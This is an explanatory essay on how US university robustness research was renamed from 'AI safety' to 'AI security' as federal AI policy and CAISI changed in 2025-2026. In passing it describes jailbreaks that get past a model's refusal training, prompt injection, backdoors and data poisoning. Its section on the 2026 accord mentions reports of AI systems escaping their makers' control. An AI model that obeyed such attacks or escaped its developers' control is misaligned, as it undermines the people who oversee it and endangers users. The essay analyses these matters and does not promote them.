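# From AI safety to AI security: how US university research groups responded to the 2025 policy shift

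## What AI safety and AI security mean, and how robustness groups came to use the first name

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing harm, and AI security is research on protecting them against deliberate attack. Much university work fits either definition, most clearly research on robustness, which studies whether a model keeps working as intended when its inputs differ from its training data. Adversarial robustness covers cases in which someone deliberately manipulates the inputs or the training data. For most of the 2010s, US groups in this area called their subject adversarial machine learning, or grouped it with privacy, fairness and explanation as trustworthy machine learning. Between about 2021 and 2024, many of them started calling it AI safety. In 2025 the US government dropped "safety" from its AI policy and renamed its AI Safety Institute, and "AI security"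 began to replace "AI safety".

That makes two changes of name in about five years. A group that called its work safety and then security, as each term came into favour, may have been following its funders. It may also have been doing security research all along under the name of safety, or the new name may be changing what it studies. Choosing between these explanations requires some agreement on what the two words mean, and the people who use them professionally do not agree.

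### A checksum and a secret key

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, June 2025), a paper from Ohio State University, draws a clear distinction between the two by sorting risks by intent. It defines an AI system as safe if the system avoids unintended harm to people, environments or institutions even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. A system is secure if it withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations and so preserves its confidentiality, integrity and availability. These are the standard goals of computer security: keeping secrets secret, preventing tampering, and ensuring that legitimate users can access the system. A risk without an adversary is at most a safety problem, because a security problem requires an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to harm it, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit.

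Their example comes from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line, along with a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. To detect damage, Bob applies the same rule to the message he receives, *m′*, and compares CRC(*m′*) with *S*. Suppose, for a simplified version, that the rule is to add the digits and keep the last digit of the sum. The message 417 then has the checksum 2. If noise turns the message into 517, Bob computes 3 instead of the 2 Alice sent, and knows that something went wrong.

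Now an adversary, Eve, is on the line and wants Bob to read 517. She changes the message to 517, uses the public rule to compute its checksum, 3, and sends both. Bob's check passes. A longer or more complex checksum would not have helped, because Eve could compute that too.

Alice and Bob can detect Eve's changes with a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), where *k* is a secret key that only they hold. Eve can still alter the message, but without *k* she cannot work out the code for the altered version. If the code is *n* bits long, a blind guess succeeds about once in 2ⁿ tries. Bob computes MAC(*m′*, *k*), finds a mismatch and discards the message. The code also detects accidental changes caused by noise.

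Lin and colleagues use the example to argue that the two fields need different tools, error-detecting codes for safety and cryptography for security. But in the example, cryptography protects against both Eve and noise, while error-detecting codes protect only against noise. If machine learning worked like this, adversarial robustness would just be the harder version of safety research, and which name robustness groups chose would hardly matter.

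The comparison with authentication codes seems to hold only partly for machine learning. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) suggested that systems built to survive worst-case adversaries might also cope better with rare accidents. Lin and colleagues agree that some techniques help with both, but they warn that aggressive adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks against it, can make the model less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs. An authentication code has no comparable drawback, because Alice's honest messages arrive exactly as they would have without it.

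Under the Ohio State definitions, a typical robustness group does both safety and security research. Its work on coping with natural changes in the data is safety research, while its work on manipulated inputs, poisoned training data and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker slips into the text a model reads) is security research. For example, a model that misreads an X-ray because of a blemish in the image has a safety problem, but if it makes the same mistake because somebody tampered with its training data, it has a security problem.

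### Why the line is hard to draw

Jailbreaks are hard to classify by intent. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, for instance to extract instructions for building a weapon. Because jailbreaking is deliberate, Lin and colleagues put defence against it under security. But a jailbreak works by overcoming the model's training to refuse, and they list that kind of training, along with content filters, among the tools of safety. They accept that misuse often falls where the two fields overlap.

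Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, draw the line somewhat differently, by what the work is trying to protect. Safety work deals with the harm that follows when an AI system fails. Security work protects particular components, properties or functions of the system, sometimes with little regard to the type of harm that could follow. They think this distinction could clear up part of a dispute over whether jailbreaks are worth worrying about. Someone who asks how much damage a jailbroken answer does may not worry if the same text is a web search away, while someone who asks whether the safeguard held will still count it as a failure.

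Others use "safety" more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". The report is part of a series that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. It uses "security" only for resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. It defines robustness as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, which expressly includes resisting malicious users. By these definitions, coaxing weapon instructions out of a chatbot exposes a safety failure and stealing its source code exposes a security failure, whereas Lin and colleagues would call both security failures.

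AI safety therefore has two current senses. The narrow one, which the Ohio State paper prefers, covers only unintended harm, while the broad one also includes misuse. Lin and colleagues trace the broad sense to the field's early years, when the worry was a hypothetical superintelligence and "safety" meant protecting humanity from it, whatever the cause of the harm. The term kept this broad sense as more risks were added.

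In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a still wider definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes research on bias, privacy and misinformation. They concede that the field often doesn't use the term this way, and that many researchers reserve it for work on catastrophes caused by future systems. They argue that the boundary matters because it affects who collaborates with whom, which trends people take seriously, and whom officials treat as an expert.

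Their test depends on a project's aim, which is easy to restate. A group that has spent years on adversarial attacks can truthfully say that fewer successful attacks mean less harm, and so qualify as a safety group without changing any of its experiments. This is a large part of why the names alone are poor evidence of what a group was doing.

Chinese ordinarily uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", so the choice of name hardly comes up. A Chinese-speaking group can do either kind of research, or move from one to the other, without changing what it calls its work. In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), Zhao (2026), of Wuhan University, thinks this does real damage and proposes a separate word, *anbao* (安保), for security. Zhao would start with new papers and textbooks and leave the official names of laws and standards unchanged.

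Zhao's best example is a self-driving car whose developer claims to have a countermeasure for every hazard it has identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on software updates and installs one that changes a threshold in the car's perception system. This makes the developer's claim false, for a reason that ordinary hazard analysis doesn't cover. Reviewers who know the problem only as *anquan* may ask for a longer list of hazards without asking who might attack the update system.

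Zhao also borrows a distinction from the safety engineers Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety is about the system harming its environment and security is about the environment harming the system. This works well for a faulty brake or a stolen password, but less well for the problems that robustness groups study. When somebody alters a stop sign so that a car drives through it, the environment harms the system, and the system then endangers its environment.

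### From spam filters to safety agendas

Adversarial robustness began as a security subject. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, dates it to 2004, when work on spam filters showed that a few well-chosen changes could get an email past a simple filter and still leave it readable. Spammers misspelled telltale words and added harmless ones. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks into those on the training data and those on the finished model. A 2007 workshop at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had "computer security" in its title.

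The subject became popular in 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues showed that image-recognition networks fail on pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice. Such pictures are the best-known "adversarial examples". Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers in the two years before they wrote, and they were a little irritated that so many newcomers dated the field from 2014 and rediscovered things spam researchers already knew. Their framework describes an attacker by goal, knowledge of the target and ability to manipulate data, and it classifies attacks as violations of integrity, availability or privacy. Lin and colleagues later defined AI security in very similar terms.

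In the same years, "safety" referred to accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five research problems, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or switch off its own vision so that it would see no mess. It might need more supervision than people could practically give, or try a wet mop on an electrical socket. The fifth problem was robustness to distributional shift, because habits learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor. Formally, developers train a model on data from one distribution, *p*₀, and deploy it on another, *p\**. They want it to perform well on *p\** most of the time and to signal when it is performing badly.

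*p\** differs from *p*₀ because the world is varied, not because an adversary chose the difference to make the model fail. Security appears in the paper's closing list of related topics, next to privacy and fairness, as the question of what a malicious adversary could do to a machine learning system. That entry cites the papers on adversarial examples, and misuse has its own entry. The paper therefore included robustness in the 2016 safety agenda but treated adversarial robustness as a related topic.

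In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues included security problems in their agenda for safety research. They named four problems, listing robustness first and describing it as resilience to "adversaries, unusual situations, and Black Swan events" (Black Swans are rare, extreme and unexpected events). The second, monitoring, covered malicious use and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model, such as a piece of jewellery that makes a face-recognition lock open for whoever wears it. The third was alignment, making systems pursue the goals people intend for them. The fourth included defence against cyberattacks. Two of the four authors, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, had also co-written the 2016 paper. Another, Nicholas Carlini, had published attacks on neural networks at one of the main computer security conferences in 2017.

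In the 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues gave old work a new label and also urged researchers to broaden it. Much research on adversarial examples had used a mathematical version of the problem in which the attacker may add a perturbation δ to an image only if its size stays under a small limit, ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that a malware writer only has to get a program past the detector and doesn't need to make it look almost identical to a harmless one. Their safety agenda thus included a request one would expect from a security researcher, that attackers be modeled more realistically.

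*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the later of the two agendas as wider because it adds monitoring and systemic effects. That agenda also included adversaries, which mattered at least as much to robustness groups because their existing papers now addressed a listed safety problem.

The name "AI safety" spread after 2022. By 2025 Harding and Kirk-Giannini could list adversarial robustness among the ordinary topics of AI safety without defending the choice. In the same month *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matched particular causes of distribution shift with particular safety problems and argued that methods for addressing one could be used for the other. This was a modest step, since distributional shift had been listed as a safety problem since 2016. These works show robustness research being relabeled as AI safety, but none counts the groups that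 adopted the name, so the scale of this first relabeling is uncertain. The second relabeling is the move toward "AI security" after January 2025.

Robustness groups had reasons to adopt the name "AI safety". Philanthropic funders had begun to support AI safety as a field. Lin and colleagues classify adversarial robustness as security in their paper, but they thank Schmidt Sciences for a "Safety Science" award, alongside federal grants. The public started paying attention after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and newspapers and legislators used the word "safety". Governments made the word official when Britain announced an AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and the United States set up its own.

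The timing limits how much these attractions can explain. Hendrycks and colleagues added adversaries to the safety agenda in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT and two years before the first government institute. Of the three attractions, only philanthropic money was available early enough to have influenced that decision, though all three could have influenced the groups that adopted the name later.

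## What the US government changed in 2025 and 2026

Between January 2025 and December 2026, the Trump administration changed the names, mandates, staffing and day-to-day work of federal AI bodies, but rarely all at once. A new name therefore didn't necessarily mean a new mandate or more money, and an office that kept its name, mandate and budget could still do less. Most of the changes concern the AI Safety Institute, a small office that the Biden administration set up in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. The dates matter for explaining why university groups changed their names, because a group that did so before the government signaled a change can't have been responding to that signal.

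### How the institute lost the word "safety"

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That order had set out eight principles, the first being that AI "must be safe and secure", and had called for standardised evaluations of AI systems. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (reproduced on the legal reference site CustomsMobile), which made it US policy to keep and extend the country's "global AI dominance" for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and human wellbeing. Trump's advisers had 180 days to write an action plan for this policy. The US AI Safety Institute kept its name but no longer had the presidential order behind much of its work.

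In February, Vice President JD Vance said at an AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The US institute's staff were not invited. After the summit, Britain announced that it would drop "safety" from its own institute's name. The following week, Axios reported that the administration was including the US institute in its mass firings of probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with weak job protection. Most of the institute's staff were probationary because it was new. Axios could not determine whether the administration objected to their work or was firing them because they were the easiest to fire. By late May, the institute had narrowly escaped the largest cuts.

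Lawmakers from both parties had backed a bill to drop "safety" from the institute's name before Vance's speech. In February 2025, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said he would reintroduce legislation to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

The administration seems to have been undecided about the name until very late. On May 29, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* cited two sources on a plan that would have kept the word "safety". One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the office largely the same responsibilities. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that officials knew roughly what the office would do before they settled on its name.

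Five days later, on June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks:

- develop guidelines and voluntary standards for measuring and improving the security of AI systems;
- make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security;
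- assess American and rival countries' AI systems, and the state of international competition;
- look for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence in rival countries' systems, including backdoors;
- coordinate evaluations with other agencies, among them the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies;
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and work for US dominance of international AI standards.

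CAISI was to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". All three examples typically involve somebody who intends harm, so they belong to AI safety only in the broad sense. The list doesn't include a model that causes harm by accident, or one that acts against its developers' wishes without an attacker. "Such as" leaves room for other risks, but "demonstrable" was presumably meant to discourage the more speculative ones. The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the institute's old name.

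The word "security" appears throughout CAISI's list of tasks but not in its new name. An American research group that began calling its work "AI security" in the summer of 2025 could therefore have taken the word from CAISI's mandate or from Britain.

Observers mostly saw continuity in the work. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reported that guidance, testing and evaluation would continue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier agreed to work with the institute on safety evaluations. It identified the campaign against foreign regulation as new. In 2024 the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had spoken of reducing the risks of models and of watermarking AI-generated content so that people can recognize it, but Lutnick's list doesn't include watermarking. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group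 Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the change as the continuation of a core mission under a new name. That seems fair for the testing of advanced models but less so for the rest of the institute's work. The announcement contained nothing about money or staff, and CAISI stayed inside NIST.

### The AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the White House published the action plan that Trump had ordered in January. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by Trump that it is a national security imperative for the United States to "achieve and maintain unquestioned ...". In the introduction, the White House compares AI to the space race and argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) reprinted the introduction with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025).

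After that opening, the plan contains a surprising amount of risk research. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) cites the section on advanced models, where the White House accepts that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". The White House wanted CAISI to evaluate those risks with the developers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CAISI was also to help include AI in the standards and practices of cyberattack response teams. *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, mentions that the plan covers data poisoning and privacy attacks, which robustness groups had worked on for well over a decade.

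The plan also favoured research with no obvious connection to attackers. *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists interpretability (research that explains a model's behaviour) among the priorities. The White House proposed that DARPA, the defence research agency, lead a programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The three agencies launched AI Forge, a university programme, in June 2026.

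But the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. This was a cut to safety research by Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wide definition. Someone who uses "safety" only for work on catastrophic risks would not count it as a cut, and could have read the plan as a modest expansion of the field under other names.

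These were all recommendations. Bullock warned that the plan's value would depend on the orders and agency decisions that followed. The White House could assign CAISI many tasks, but it needed Congress to fund them.

### The consortium returns under a new name

Universities were most directly connected to the institute through its consortium, in which companies, universities and nonprofits work with NIST on measuring AI systems. It began in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with about 200 members. NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium on May 29, 2026, almost a year after the institute dropped "Safety" from its own name. NIST said the consortium had more than 280 member organisations and invited others to apply. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment to their research agreements, in addition to a new agreement that NIST had sent them in March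 2025.

NIST announced six task groups. They will:

- draft standards for testing whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use;
- build tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI;
- identify gaps in the science of evaluation;
- work with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, on the failings of language models, so that analysts can rely on them;
- write templates for documenting datasets and models;
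- share methods for evaluating chemical and biological risks, in a group restarted from the old consortium.

No group has "safety" in its title, and only the last has "security". The most common theme is measurement. NIST also gave the consortium the purposes of encouraging innovation and the use of American AI. The new vocabulary had not spread throughout NIST, however. The group working with IARPA still has "bias" in its title and misinformation among its topics, ten months after the White House asked NIST to remove misinformation from the risk framework.

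FedScoop found in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* that NIST had published no records of the old consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, which makes its work hard to compare with the new consortium's. In July 2026, NIST said in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that much of the previous work would continue and that activities would "resume in earnest" in August, which implies that the consortium had not been doing much. The figure of 280 is for the old consortium's membership, and some of those organisations may never have signed the amendment.

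Under a clause in the amended agreement, members may describe their part in the consortium only with a short text written by NIST, about measurements that promote "innovative and secure development and use of AI". They may repost NIST's announcements, but NIST wants to review opinion articles and other outside pieces before publication, and warns that it will act against members whose statements go beyond the approved text. A university that describes its membership as work on "secure" AI is therefore using wording that NIST requires, which is not evidence of what its researchers study or how they see their work.

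### More tasks for CAISI, and less to see

On June 2, 2026, four days after the administration renamed the consortium, Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The executive order opens by attacking burdensome regulation, but it also tells agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to new models before release. The administration had spent a year criticising this kind of oversight. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), called the order the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI.

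On June 25 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law, so that a future commerce secretary could not eliminate it in a reorganisation. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which has the same initials. Sixteen months earlier, Obernolte had wanted "advancement and reliability" in the name.

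The bill would authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, but Congress would have to provide the money separately. It had provided up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called his own bill's figure insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts it could hire. On the same day, the committee backed a bill to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives academic researchers computing power. Obernolte, a Republican, still spoke of safety when he said it would help them build "safe and trustworthy AI".

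The administration hired a CAISI director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 8, found that CAISI still had no permanent leader and that the head of NIST was filling in. CAISI's allocation was still $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

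CAISI had also stopped publishing its research, including reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began asking why. That month, the White House finished the framework for testing models before release but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10.

Control of CAISI also seems to be moving to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news website The Information on October 12 that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, around the time of the short-lived director, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run CAISI. In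 November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

These sources are all anonymous, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. But a White House official and two people who have left government gave broadly similar accounts. Some critics fear political staff could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money.

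The lack of published evaluations may matter more than the reporting line for judging how the new name affected the work. In 2025 outsiders could compare CAISI's tasks with its predecessor's and see that model testing had continued. Since mid-2026 they can't check whether CAISI is doing more testing, less, or the same amount on different risks. Academic researchers also can't reproduce or criticise unpublished evaluations.

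### From AI to "super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, after a meeting with technology executives at the White House, the administration presented a safety agreement with AI companies and a new name for AI, "Super Intelligence". Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, described the agreement and the executive order as separate documents, and they have little in common apart from the new name.

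The agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" after a series of reports about AI systems escaping their makers' control, a risk Lutnick had not listed in 2025. At the launch, Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Reuters reported the first firm dates in early December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. As of November, the administration had not explained how it would check that companies keep their promises. But its request, made 19 months after Vance's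 speech in Paris, covered much of what people usually mean by AI safety.

The other document was an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order uses the term for whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, namely a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives set by people. That definition, which Executive Order 14179 had also used in January 2025, covers even the spam filters that researchers learned to fool in 2004. Researchers and AI companies, however, normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities.

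Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), confirmed that the order does not change the legal definition of AI. The definition could still change, because Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that Kratsios had 60 days to draft a new one, which put the deadline in late November. But only Congress can amend the statute, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, still gave the old definition on December 6.

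NIST retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence* within a day, though the page dates from 2017 and its links still lead to the "AI Risk Management Framework". By October 12 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, its third official name in 16 months. According to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a new Super Intelligence Task Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. The choice of an intelligence chief to lead this work is better evidence of the government's priorities than the new term is.

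Some parts of government still use the older term. Giella found that officials had mostly complied, but half of the 12 science projects in a recent Energy Department announcement had "AI" in their names. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts quoted in the military press find the new term more aspirational than accurate. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Trump has called people who still use that term "the enemy".

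The clearest example of a change in wording alone is on the National Security Agency (NSA) website, where "AI" has become "SI", short for super intelligence. The agency opened an AI Security Center in 2023. The page for its *Super Intelligence Security Center* now defines "SI security" as protecting SI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". A system can learn the wrong thing from poisoned training data, do it because of a manipulated input, and reveal it by leaking private information. Robustness groups have long studied all three problems, and the page also lists the standard goals of computer security. The NSA claims "decades-long SI expertise", which can only be true if SI means AI.

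The new term has so far mattered little to university researchers. The law firm Wiley (2026) explains in a note to clients, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, that existing grants and contracts keep their wording unless an agency or Congress changes it. The firm expects the term to appear in future solicitations, which agencies use to invite funding applications. A group that applies for a federal grant in 2027 may therefore describe experiments it had already planned as research on "SI security".

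## The view that research groups choose the name their funders want

One view of the two relabelings is that research groups mostly changed their wording to suit funders and kept doing the same work. A robustness group, for example, might write "security" in its next proposal because the funding call uses the word, then run the experiments it had already planned. Laboratories change their methods slowly because doctoral students spend years on one problem, the group has built its software and datasets around it, and other researchers know the group for it. Rewriting a title or a grant summary takes an afternoon. Funders also read the summary long before they see any results, so a group under pressure will change its wording first, and may never have to change its work if the new wording satisfies the funder.

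The argument depends on funders paying attention to wording, and in 2025 they did. Eos reported that by early February, staff at the National Science Foundation (NSF) were using keywords to check thousands of existing projects for conflicts with Trump's executive orders. A judge then blocked the government from freezing grant money, but NSF said it would continue the review, according to Scientific American's *Inside the NSF's Effort to Scour Research Grants for Violations*. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, software sorts awards into more than 300 spending categories based on their text. In December 2025, NIH added a screen that reportedly checks applications against at least 235 terms. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes both systems. *GrantCheck* describes an AI tool that applicants can use to fit their applications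 to the new language requirements.

The same reasoning applies to labels that researchers adopt when a funder likes them. An Agriculture Department scientist told the news outlet Grist that a project on growing plants without soil had carried a climate label only to "satisfy the previous Biden administration". Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency cut the project along with everything else marked "CC", for climate change. The account is in Government Executive's reprint of Grist's article, *At the National Science Foundation, 'climate change' is disappearing from proposals* (2026). A group that took up "AI safety" when philanthropists and governments favoured it could have been in a similar position in 2025.

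### The March 2025 agreement

The most direct evidence about AI research is the agreement that NIST sent to members of its AI consortium in early March 2025. B&T's *Trump wants America First AI in a bid to remove AI safety*, which summarises WIRED's original report, says that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and added the aim of reducing "ideological biases". It also says that NIST dropped a passage about tools for tracking misinformation. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reports that the previous agreement had strongly encouraged members to find and fix discriminatory behaviour in AI models, particularly over gender, race, age and economic inequality.

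Biometric Update said scientists were told to delete the three phrases from their own objectives, whereas B&T said NIST had changed its list of expected skills. If B&T is right, NIST edited its own document and left members to draw their own conclusions.

Members had a hint from the agreement that the word "safety" was falling out of favor three months before the institute dropped it. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that by April the campaign against "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners.

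The changes affected some researchers much more than others. The agreement gave robustness groups, such as those that study attacks on image classifiers, a reason to change their name, since they could continue the same work under a new label. Fairness groups, such as those that study discrimination by hiring software, had a reason to change their research because the consortium no longer included their subject.

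It was also fairly weak pressure. Under federal law, an agency can contribute staff and equipment to this type of cooperative research agreement but cannot pay its partners, so no member risked losing a grant under it. Academics had larger worries about money. Jason Corso, a computer science professor at the University of Michigan, compared the administration's AI policy to a Trojan horse because he thought its message about American leadership concealed the dismantling of federal research funding. He was reacting to planned layoffs at NIST, which Biometric Update put at 497 people.

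### How much rewording researchers did

Many US scientists say they have changed how they describe their work. SciOPS, a survey programme at Arizona State University, found that 55% of academic scientists had edited keywords in research proposals since January 2025. *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, an article by two of the researchers that Techdirt republished, gives the keyword item as "reviewed or adjusted", so some of the 55% may have checked their keywords without changing them. The article reports responses from 280 scientists at 131 universities. Almost half had reframed research topics out of concern for their work or careers, and more than a third had abandoned plans for at least one topic. The sample included computer and information scientists, but the published results do not separate them from biologists or geographers.

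A larger survey, Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, does give separate results for computer scientists. It received 4,003 responses in autumn 2025. About 38% of the computer scientists said federal policy had reduced the research money available to them, close to the 40% for all fields, so they had a similar financial reason to adapt. One in five respondents had avoided a topic because of state laws or policies, and computer scientists were about as likely as social scientists to have done so. But the survey had no question about rewording. Its response rate was also under 3%, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

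The texts of grants are better evidence than surveys because they do not depend on who responds. Grist counted 889 NSF grants with "climate change" in the title or abstract in 2023 and 148 in 2025, a fall of 83%, though Grist reported it as 77%. Mentions of "extreme weather" rose over the same period, which suggests that some applicants had swapped one phrase for the other. But NSF also approved fewer climate grants, and the totals do not show how much of the fall came from each cause.

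Researchers can study NIH grants more closely because they can compare successive versions of the same project's abstract. BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* summarises a study of 17,701 grants. For 1,967 of them, the researchers compared the 2024 and 2025 abstracts and found that diversity-related words had disappeared at ten times the rate of other words. The study's overall trend is harder to interpret because the sharpest drop, from 11.1 to 5.4 such words per 1,000, came between October and November 2024, before Trump took office. NIH takes months to review an application, so applicants can hardly have written November's grants in response to that month's election. Either the mix of grants was different or somebody edited the abstracts later.

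Xie and colleagues followed 5,461 continuing NIH projects whose 2024 summaries contained at least one of the 235 screened terms. A year later, 39.7% of the summaries contained none. In the previous year, only 4 of 5,242 summaries had lost all their screened terms, although the edit would have been easy to make. The editing was also careful, in that summaries that used a screened word only in an innocent phrase such as "a minority of cells" rarely lost it.

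These projects kept their funding, and much of the research seems to have continued. Among clinical trials linked to projects that had dropped the name of a population such as Hispanic Americans, 4.5% had stopped early by September 2026, compared with 2.5% where the summary was unchanged, a difference that could easily be chance. But the edits often changed more than vocabulary. Reviewers compared 150 pairs of summaries that had lost every screened term, without knowing which version came first, and in 47% of pairs they agreed that the later version had dropped or redefined some of the stated research. Xie and colleagues could not see who made the edits, and NIH had not left researchers to decide for themselves. In March 2025 it told its officials to ask for revised applications with "the DEI language removed" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). Officials have nevertheless denied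 that NIH had a list of banned words, according to R&D World's *NIH employees warn of institutionalized destruction one year after Bethesda Declaration*.

Economists changed what they wrote without any such request. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) studied 28,081 working papers, which economists circulate before peer review and without needing federal approval. They searched the abstracts for words that the government had reportedly flagged, counting only uses that concerned gender, race or the environment. About one in nine abstracts contained such a word. After January 2025, that share fell by 2.5 percentage points at universities that depend heavily on federal money, relative to those that depend on it less. The result was similar when they excluded papers that acknowledged federal funding.

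This finding supports the claim that researchers respond to funders, but it fits less well with the claim that they change only their words. About half of the decline came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment, so some economists seem to have moved to other questions. The estimate just misses the 5% threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.052), and it shrinks when Rohner and colleagues classify each author by their own university instead of by the universities of the whole team.

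None of these text studies focuses on AI research, and most of the flagged words have little to do with it. One exception is "bias", which was on the list that Rohner and colleagues used. Machine learning researchers use it both for discrimination and for ordinary statistical error. Groups that study fairness therefore had a reason to edit their abstracts that groups working only on adversarial attacks lacked.

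### Opportunism or translation

Critics of renamed research usually suspect the researchers of fooling the funder. *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, quotes an analyst named Rasmussen, who thought applicants might be dropping certain terms "while still pursuing the same sorts of ideologically tilted research". One could make a similar complaint about an AI group that calls its experiments "safety" for a philanthropist and "security" for a defence agency.

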